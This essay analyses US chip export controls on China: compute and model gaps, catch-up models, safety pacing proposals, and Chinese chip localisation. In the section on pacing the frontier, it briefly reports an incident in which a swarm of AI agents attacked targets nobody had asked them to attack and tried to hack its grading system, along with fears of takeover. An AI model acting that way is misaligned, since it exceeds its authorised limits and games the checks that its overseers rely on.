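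These ratios are inexact because they depend on what kind of arithmetic one counts. Most of the chips at Horinger are Ascend 910Cs, which Cottier and Bye rate at 0.76 of an H100, higher than Somala and Bye's rating for the newer Ascend 950.

### How far Chinese models trail

The gap between models is much smaller and harder to measure. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes Stanford University researchers who wrote in spring 2026 that China appeared to have "nearly erased any U.S. lead". Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* put China's lag at several months or more and found a clear American lead across tests of mathematics, coding and long tasks.

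Recent estimates of the American lead are higher. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post from the same week, described the lead as growing from between three and six months to nine.

The nine-month lead is a forecast. A rule from mid-November can't have slowed models that Chinese companies had already trained. The forecast also doesn't isolate the effect of chips. Parekh describes three sources of American help that the US government and AI companies moved to block in the same month: smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation is a form of diffusion and doesn't depend on who owns the chips. If the lead reaches nine months, it will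 be hard to tell which restriction was responsible.

A lead of a given number of months is also a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If the leader improves twice as quickly as before, a country that remains six months behind faces twice the capability gap. Even a short lag could then leave its models far less capable than the leader's.

### What money, talent and energy explain

Chinese laboratories have less money than American ones, as well as fewer chips. Brookings names both as constraints, as did Chan in testimony to a House of Representatives committee in April 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and four American companies together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. If compute were proportional to spending, Alibaba's would have been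 less than a quarter of Microsoft's even without export controls.

That comparison probably overstates the role of money. A company that can't buy the best chips has less reason to plan a large budget. If its models are weaker as a result, it also earns less money to spend on the next ones. So the controls may cause some of the difference in spending.

*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's fast-growing electricity supply could help it narrow the gap. Plentiful power lets a developer run more chips and worry less about their efficiency, but it doesn't produce the chips. A shortage of electricity can't explain why Chinese models trail, and they might trail by more without this advantage.

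Talent is the hardest factor to separate from compute. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* argues that blocking chips may buy time but that the American edge depends on keeping global talent, education and research infrastructure. But researchers tend to go where they can use the most compute, so chip controls could also affect where talent goes.

The evidence for the controls is strongest near the start of the chain. Without advanced lithography machines, SMIC can't make chips as dense as those of Nvidia's supplier, and the rules stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best products. Further along, money also matters, and diffusion shrinks any lag the shortage causes. Consistent with this evidence, Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China's progress but can't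 secure lasting American leadership.

### Why a six-month lead can take a year to erase

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long a leader could stop before its rival caught up. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a developer at full speed gets through this period in 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, but because returns diminish, a developer needs four times as much research compute to go twice as fast.

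Diminishing returns are one reason why a large shortage of compute may produce a short lag. A follower with a twenty-fifth of the leader's research compute would work at about a fifth of the leader's pace, other things being equal. It could still keep up for a while by learning from the leader. In the model,

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × gap,

where δ is the share of the capability gap that diffusion closes each month.

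Suppose the leader stops, and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed. The follower's research covers the same distance every month, but diffusion covers a share of a shrinking gap, so it contributes less and less. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ,

where ln is the natural logarithm and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops.

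For example, if a follower is six months behind and keeping pace, with diffusion supplying about 80% of its progress, then u is 3.9 and δ is about 0.132, so it needs 12 months to catch up. It closes the first half of the gap in less than four months and the second half in more than eight, because by then it has little left to learn from the leader and depends on its own slow research. A follower keeping pace without learning from the leader would need only six months, because its progress would not slow as the gap closed.

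Gan states that the inputs are illustrative. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time both come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan uses them to calculate what share of the follower's initial progress must come from diffusion. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, that share is 81%. Nobody has measured it for any real country, and it is sensitive to the length of the lead. With the simple formula and the same 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply 94% and an eight-month lead 58%.

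Gan then tests what would lengthen the 12 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which stands in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months. Halving diffusion, which stands in for better protection of algorithms, adds 2.9 months. These figures are not directly comparable, because halving growth leaves the follower's present speed unchanged and only slows its future growth. Small cuts to the follower's own research or to diffusion have equal effects, with a 10% cut in either adding about 0.6 months. Gan does not consider what each policy would cost or whether it is feasible.

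The follower in Gan's main case is weaker than China seems to be. Its own research proceeds as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute, while Rhodium Group's sixfold gap would give China about 17%. A follower with that much compute does its own research at roughly 0.4 times the leader's pace. In a similar case of Gan's, with less diffusion and the same six-month lag, the follower catches up in 7.6 months. In another, which is close to a twelvefold compute gap, it takes 9.1 months. The match is rough because national compute isn't the same as research compute, but it suggests that China might take less than a year to catch up from six months behind. In a pause, that time would shrink further as China kept adding chips.

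### Whether leaders spend a lead on safety

A leader can use its spare months to test its systems or to get further ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing course. First, AI began to advance much faster in the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

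The plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help because of legal obstacles.
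- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He dismisses the 2023 calls for a pause because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He argues that coordinated pacing would provide this time without giving up the American lead.

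*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Rhodium Group reasons that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can safely limit itself only if China slows down too, which makes the case for very strict controls. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) agrees that the United States could slow down and stay ahead, but says it must also get serious about securing Chinese restraint.

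One objection is that leaders have so far used their lead to go faster. American companies were ahead throughout the summer of 2026, when, by Amodei's account, progress accelerated. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (post reproduced in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). CSIS says American policy aims to push China back while propelling the United States towards artificial general intelligence.

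In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that AI companies should set the pace of AI development. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public when Amodei called for restraint. A company in first place could benefit from limits that preserve the current ranking. That is a reason to have governments write and enforce the limits, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a mistake.

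Some evidence points the other way. According to Karpf, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the proposal, and Amodei reports in the sequel that outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic. Amodei also says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for safety, though he concedes in the same passage that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A company gives up little by responding favourably, and evaluators can confirm a slowdown but don't cause one.

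A lead over China gives companies time to be cautious but little reason to be. It also does not slow the race among American developers, which Amodei's second step is meant to do. If that step fails, those developers will probably use the extra months gained from chip controls to compete with each other.

### Limits that backfire when the rival keeps racing

Even a leader that wants to be careful can choose a limit that makes matters worse. Gan compares several policies for the leader while the follower continues at full speed, looking at the risk that AI causes a catastrophe or escapes human control during the takeoff period. In the scenario, this risk is 75% for the leader alone at full speed, which is another illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project. It is 80% with both countries racing.

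| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger | Chance if both countries' projects run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with continued safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| Capability research may use only an older model | 87% | 97% |
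| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |

The last two policies, the older-model rule and the ceiling, raise the total risk from 80% to 87% and 97% when the leader has a rival, although they cut it from 75% to 68% and 65% when there is none. Both slow the leader mainly towards the end of the takeoff period, when its systems are most capable and each month carries the most risk. This gives the follower time to narrow the gap and develop dangerous systems of its own, on which it has done less safety work. The follower's share of the total risk rises from 13 percentage points to 36 under the older-model rule and 47 under the ceiling.

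Amodei's sequel proposes speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. Gan doesn't model that proposal, but such limits would presumably also take effect late, so they may depend on China slowing down too.

In the model, the leader cuts the risk from 80% to 57% by moving compute from customers to safety. This reduces its revenue but doesn't slow it down or shorten its lead. The leader could do this without chip controls if it were willing to earn less.

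The 12-month pause does best in the first column and is the clearest case of a lead making the leader safer. But it uses up the entire lead, leaving the leader no time to respond if the follower is closer than it thought. The result also assumes an 18-month takeoff period. If takeoff lasts 36 months, the best pause leaves a 49% risk.

The second column drops the assumption that the first country to finish can protect everyone from the other's systems. The pause then cuts the risk only from 99% to 94%, because the follower still builds the same dangerous technology and its safety work advances half as fast as the leader's. If the follower's safety work advanced as fast as the leader's, the risk after the same pause would be 62%. Chip controls can delay when a rival builds such systems, but they don't make the rival more careful in building them.

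## How withholding chips pushes a rival to build its own

A chip shortage slows a follower but also gives it reasons to look for substitutes. When foreign chips become scarce, domestic chipmakers gain customers who used to ignore them, and their government has a stronger case for funding them. Developers also work harder on methods that need fewer operations. Whether these responses cancel the effect of the controls depends on how far the follower would have advanced without the controls.

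### Why buyers switch to worse chips

New chipmakers struggle because customers want chips that already work well. A chipmaker with few customers earns little, gets few reports of faults and attracts few programmers to write software for its chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

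Chinese officials had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The controls gave companies their own reason to buy them by raising the risk of losing foreign supply. Suppose a company can do its computing for $100 million a year with foreign chips or $140 million with domestic ones, and a sudden loss of foreign supply would cost it $500 million. If the chance of a cut-off is 5% a year, foreign chips cost $125 million a year on average and are still cheaper. If the chance rises to 10%, they cost $150 million, and the company switches to domestic chips.

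Chinese companies have also moved to domestic suppliers for older, simpler chips, which the American controls mostly don't cover. CSIS reports that they did so partly as a hedge against future controls.

Before the controls tightened, Chinese companies supplied 10% to 15% of the chip-making equipment sold in China. Their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, passing the government's target of 30%. The research firm TrendForce expects domestic suppliers to have half the Chinese market for AI chips in 2026. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, in Tom's Hardware, cites analysts who expect a much larger share.

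CSIS credits the controls with this shift, though it concedes that comprehensive data on localisation don't exist. Its before-and-after figures also can't show how much of the shift came from the controls and how much from the estimated $150 billion that the Chinese government has put into the industry since 2014.

### Tracing the effect through trade data

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, provides a stricter test. It uses monthly exports of 32 semiconductor products from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024 to examine what changed after four rounds of American controls, from June 2020 to November 2023.

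The study uses a triple difference, which compares restricted products sold to China with the same products sold elsewhere and with unrestricted products sold to China. Suppose sales of etching machines to China rise by half, while sales of etching machines to other countries and of silicon wafers to China stay level. Under this method, the rise counts as an effect of the controls, because neither a worldwide boom in etching machines nor a general rise in Chinese demand can explain it.

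American chip exports to China fell by 22% to 36%, depending on the statistical model. American exports of chip-making equipment showed no clear change, but other countries' exports of equipment to China rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. Exports from the EU more than doubled. Only Taiwan, whose chip industry works closely with American companies, sold China less equipment, and its exports fell by 38%. The overall increase became clear after about eight months and then persisted.

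This result would be misleading if the Chinese government had decided, for its own reasons, to favour the same products that the United States restricted. Bonnet and colleagues raise this problem, and when they allowed for shifts in demand across broader groups of products, the 66% rise shrank to about 37%, which is still large. Some of the rise was probably stockpiling, since Chinese buyers expected the Dutch and Japanese governments to add their own controls, as both did in 2023.

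The trade figures also don't distinguish advanced machines from older ones. They show that China bought more tools, but not that it used them to make better AI chips. China's share of world chip output rose by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023, but Bonnet and colleagues think the increase came from factories the government had planned years earlier.

Stock market listings are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Morgan Stanley studied 229 companies that joined Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026, according to TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*. About one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 worked on products for which China depends on foreign suppliers, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. However, companies usually take years to reach the stock market, and Chinese regulators influence which ones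 get there. Companies that contribute to self-sufficiency more broadly already made up 41% of listings in 2022, and about 60% in 2026.

### A larger share of a small supply

Chinese chipmakers can take over their home market and still fall further behind Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes, generously, that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's output grows faster. The paper's figure for 2026 is 4%, which matches Somala and Bye's estimate.

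Factory space is one limit on China's chip production. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* reports that Huawei has taken 43% of SMIC's advanced production capacity in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon 11%. It describes 15 Chinese AI chip companies crowding onto the same production lines. The American rule of November 2026 may increase competition for that capacity. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule narrows the ways factories can accept advanced designs from companies without American approval. A Chinese designer that loses access to a foreign factory has to compete with Huawei for space at SMIC.

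Another bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that feed data quickly to an AI chip's processor. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was making it in volume in November 2026. Huawei was shipping its own version without naming its source. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows.

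More memory alone won't let Huawei catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply that year, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but only 11% of the computing power.

Chinese-made extreme ultraviolet lithography machines would change this outlook more than extra memory would. CSIS mentions reports that former ASML engineers have built one in a Shenzhen laboratory, using parts from older ASML machines. Chinese factories would still need machines that can print chips reliably in large numbers, and Epoch AI describes Huawei as limited for now to 5-to-7-nanometre-class processes.

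Despite these limits, Chinese chips have started to run popular models and are beginning to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham examines this claim, among others, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

### What China would have done anyway

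China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022. In 2014 and 2015 the government started its most ambitious programme, which aimed to make 70% of the country's chips at home by the end of 2025. Its main investment fund invested about $20 billion in its first phase and $28 billion in its second, which began in 2019. China would therefore have kept building factories even without the restrictions.

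The results of that programme also support the critics of the controls. Chinese companies made only about 30% of the chips China used in 2025, and customers were slow to adopt the more advanced Chinese ones. Public money could build factories but couldn't make companies buy their chips, and the controls helped bring in those buyers.

The United States was putting some pressure on China before 2022. It had acted against Huawei, and it restricted some chip exports in June 2020. The programme's start in 2014 is therefore better evidence of what China would have done without that pressure than the second phase of funding is.

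Even if the controls sped up Chinese production, they could have left China with less compute for a long time. Suppose they cut a follower's supply to a quarter of what it would have been, but make that supply grow faster. The follower breaks even after

years = ln 4 ÷ ln(growth with controls ÷ growth without).

Suppose the follower's chip supply grows by 70% a year with controls. If it would have stayed flat without them, it takes 2.6 years to reach the level it would have had anyway. If it would have grown by 50% a year because foreign chips kept improving, that takes 11 years. These growth rates are invented, but they show why a rapidly growing domestic industry doesn't by itself prove that the controls backfired. The comparison must include the imports that China lost, which would have improved every year.

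The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that 3 million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The controls have therefore probably reduced China's compute, and could keep doing so for several more years. The critics' case is stronger for the 2030s, when Chinese factories may supply chips that the United States cannot withhold. How much that supply matters depends partly on whether AI reaches its most dangerous stage before then.

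### The reopening of H200 sales

The reopening of H200 sales to China in 2026 is a rough test of whether Chinese companies bought domestic chips only because they couldn't get American ones. If so, sales of American chips should have recovered once the United States began to allow them again.

Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the US Commerce Department approved more than 879,000 from Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026. These figures come from government records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 Nvidia chips, but the records list the approved chips as not yet shipped. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department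 Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

In July, Kessler told Congress that the number of H200 chips shipped to China was still "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which licensed imports case by case. By August it had let the first chips through to ByteDance and Tencent. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Hong Kong, where most of the chips had to remain, lacked the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

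By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These figures come from unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so a company with 10,000 H200s would need almost a year for the training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations discussed above. The chips in Hong Kong had roughly four fifths as much computing power as all the AI chips that Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make in 2026.

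On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If each chip sold for about $35,000, close to what Chinese buyers paid on the unofficial market a year earlier, Nvidia would have sold about 70,000, a small fraction of the number Washington had approved.

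### Irreversible, or bound to happen?

The controls may have convinced Beijing that it could never again rely on American chips. If so, loosening the controls came too late. Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). CSIS quotes a similar remark that, after the American controls, "escaping this chokehold" matters more than temporary advances.

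On the other reading, Beijing would have restricted imports anyway once Chinese chips were good enough to replace them. Governments often protect young industries from foreign competition, and Chinese planners had set their localisation targets years before. If so, the controls explain little more than when Beijing restricted imports.

Before the US export controls, Beijing subsidised local chip suppliers but still let companies buy Nvidia's best chips. It began to ration imports only after Washington had shown that it could cut them off. This order of events suggests that the controls prompted the rationing, but Chinese chips also improved during those years, which could also explain it.

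"Irreversible" is too strong, though, because Chinese companies still want American chips and their government is holding them back. According to AsiaOne, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server in late October, roughly triple the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, with a total list price above $35 billion.

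Beijing has also made exceptions where Chinese chips are weakest. Officials told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese chips for running models, according to a report cited by AsiaOne. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. This looks like a policy of importing what China can't yet make while reserving the rest of the market for domestic suppliers.

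The reopening was also a poor test of what a lasting change in American policy would do. Washington had already stopped and restarted H20 sales in 2025, so Chinese officials had good reason to expect another reversal. Nvidia's halt in November probably reinforced any such expectation, whatever its cause. Loosening a control doesn't fully undo its effects, because buyers know that sales could stop again.

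### Doing more with fewer chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is the best-known example of a developer using scarce chips efficiently. It trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, the chips whose links Nvidia had slowed to comply with the first American rule. DeepSeek reported that the training took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours on H100s for the largest version of Llama 3.1, an American model. That model came out five months before V3 and did no better than V3 on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

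Most of the saving came from the model's design. V3 is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many parts, of which only a few process each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one eighteenth of what a model of the same size would need if it used every parameter for every token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process.

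Some of the engineering was a direct response to the export controls. To make up for slow links, DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for handling communication between chips and limited the number of machines to which the model could send each token. Google researchers had already applied the mixture of experts to language models in 2017, and it saves money with or without export controls. In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that V3's cost was roughly what one would expect from the industry's usual rate of improvement.

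The $5.6 million often quoted as DeepSeek's training cost covers only the final training, not the earlier research and experiments, which also need chips.

DeepSeek's staff have described the chip shortage as a handicap. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He estimated that, almost two years into the controls, Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, because their model design and training were half as efficient, and so was their use of data. In the December 2025 paper on their V3.2 model, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading American models because they had trained it with less compute, and that they planned to use more.

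The shortage may also have been milder than it appeared. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. If so, uncounted compute explains part of the models' apparent efficiency.

### How far better methods depend on compute

Chip controls slow progress in algorithms if researchers need large experiments to discover better methods, but do little to slow it if researchers can discover them with little compute. Studies from 2025 support both views to some extent.

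*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute their inventors used. Half would still have been possible if no developer had been allowed more than eight H100s. This suggests that a country with far fewer chips than the United States could still invent a great deal. But the count gives small adjustments the same weight as major advances.

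*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether more research work can make up for missing compute. In one version of the model, work and compute replace each other easily, but they hardly do so at all in another, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. With data on only four companies, Whitfill and Wu couldn't tell which version is right.

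A third study suggests that compute also affects how much a new method helps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its experiments with small models and results from other papers together accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from advances whose benefit grows with scale, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

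Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to train a small model, and this efficiency gain doubles with each tenfold increase in scale. At a thousand times the scale, training is 16 times as efficient, but a developer with a tenth of that compute gets only an eightfold gain. This would explain how Barnett could find that many ideas take little compute to discover even though large developers benefit most from them.

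### Why efficiency also helps the leader

Better methods help every developer who can use them, including the one with the most chips. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), such methods let more developers reach a given level of capability and let developers who already have a lot of compute go beyond it.

Suppose the leader has 600 units of compute and the follower 100, and a new method makes training four times as efficient:

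| Who uses the method | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 600 | 100 | 6 times |
| Both | 2,400 | 400 | 6 times |
| Only the follower | 600 | 400 | 1.5 times |

If the leader and the follower both use a more efficient training method, the follower can build models that were previously out of its reach, but the leader keeps its advantage, which increases if the method's benefit grows with scale. The follower narrows the gap only if it keeps the method to itself or if the method suits its own hardware better, as DeepSeek's work on slow links between chips did.

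DeepSeek published V3's main methods, so American developers could copy them. The leading American companies publish much less about how they train their models, so Chinese developers would have to obtain the unpublished methods some other way. American companies can combine DeepSeek's improvements with their own and apply both to far more chips.

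## How chip controls change who else gets capable AI

Governments may also want to keep powerful AI from terrorists, criminal groups and small hostile states. Chip controls could help by making large training runs impossible for them. But the controls could spread capable models if developers who are short of chips respond by publishing their work.

### Treating chips like enriched uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. A terrorist group can't build an atomic bomb without nuclear material, and states have kept it scarce by licensing exports, measuring shipments and warning each other about suspicious buyers. The paper argues that compute is similarly essential to powerful AI and, unlike data or algorithms, similarly easy to track.

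Under the plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, anyone selling advanced chips would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any later transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were at their recorded locations, and officials would verify the disposal of old ones. A chip can also estimate its own position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres from the time signals take to reach it, and shut down if it is in the wrong country. It could also stop working unless its maker regularly renewed a digital permit. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

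The plan targets what its proponents call rogue actors, and they hope China would take part. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium because neither country wanted terrorists to have it. China might guard its chips for the same reason. American export controls have mostly targeted China itself, so their record is only indirect evidence of how well this plan would work.

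Compute differs from uranium in two ways that matter for chip controls. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays fairly stable because it depends on physics. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts that amount at roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A developer can also train a model once and copy it without limit, whereas a country has to enrich more uranium for each new bomb.

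The trillion-parameter model discussed earlier takes 35,000 chips and 100 days to train. Running it mainly requires enough memory to hold the parameters, about a terabyte if each parameter takes one byte. Sixteen H100s have that much memory, and by the earlier rule of thumb they could run about 30 copies of the model at once. Tracking chips might stop a criminal group from acquiring 35,000 of them, but it is much less likely to stop the group from buying or renting 16. If the model is already public, chip controls can limit how many copies the group runs, but they probably can't prevent the group from running it at all.

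Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several measures.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to protect models as well as chips. They propose an international ban on publishing the weights, or trained parameters, of any model with the skill of an expert virologist, because nobody could take such a model back. They think publishing one could be much more dangerous than letting a rival superpower steal it. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls work only at certain chokepoints.

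### How falling costs weaken a compute threshold

Even if nobody published or stole a model, more people would be able to train one like it each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, adapting an idea that *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) applied to data.

For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. The other effect in the paper, the performance effect, is the benefit to large developers described earlier.

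Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first at a few large developers and spread to others later. Governments can use the time in between to prepare. For example, a leading developer could use its model to find and fix weaknesses in hospital software before criminals had a model that could exploit them.

This period may be short. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

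Suppose a government monitors every cluster of at least 1,000 H100-class chips. The table shows how many of these chips a developer would need to match the trillion-parameter model in 100 days if the compute needed for training fell 13-fold a year. The last column assumes a slower rate, with the compute halving every nine months, as Pilz and colleagues report for image classifiers between 2012 and 2022.

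| Years after the first such model | Chips needed if compute falls 13-fold a year | Chips needed if compute halves every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| 1 | 2,700 | 13,900 |
| 2 | 210 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 16 | 2,200 |
| 4 | 1 or 2 | 870 |

A developer could match the model without reaching the threshold after about 17 months at the faster rate, or after almost four years at the slower rate.

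The faster rate is probably too high for training, because Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. A developer can also make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train a smaller one. The decline slows with time, from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and what the researchers measured.

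A government could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but at the faster rate it would have to monitor clusters as small as about 200 chips after two years, including those at many universities and ordinary companies. A fixed threshold is more useful for watching the largest developers, where new dangers are likely to appear first, than for preventing others from gaining an existing capability.

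Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they seem, because the leading models are getting cheaper too. That is a good point about commercial competition, but it is less reassuring about misuse. A ransomware gang only needs a model good enough to break into a hospital network, even if much better models exist. And in biotechnology, Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may have the advantage even over defenders with better models.

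### Why Chinese laboratories publish their models

A developer that publishes a model's weights saves everyone else the cost of training it. Most leading Chinese laboratories publish their weights, and export controls may be part of the reason. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve their users while training their next models.

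Suppose a laboratory has 20,000 chips, and foreign customers want 3 million tokens a second from its trillion-parameter model. At the earlier figure of about 200 tokens a second per chip, serving them would take 15,000 chips and leave 5,000 for research. If the laboratory publishes the model, the customers can run it on their own chips and the laboratory keeps all 20,000 for other uses. It gives up revenue, but revenue is less useful to a company that can't freely buy chips.

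Publishing a model also helps a little-known company find users abroad. Foreign businesses can run it on their own servers without sending data to China, and the attention can attract investors and staff. Webster adds that people who use Alibaba's Qwen models might later buy Chinese cloud services.

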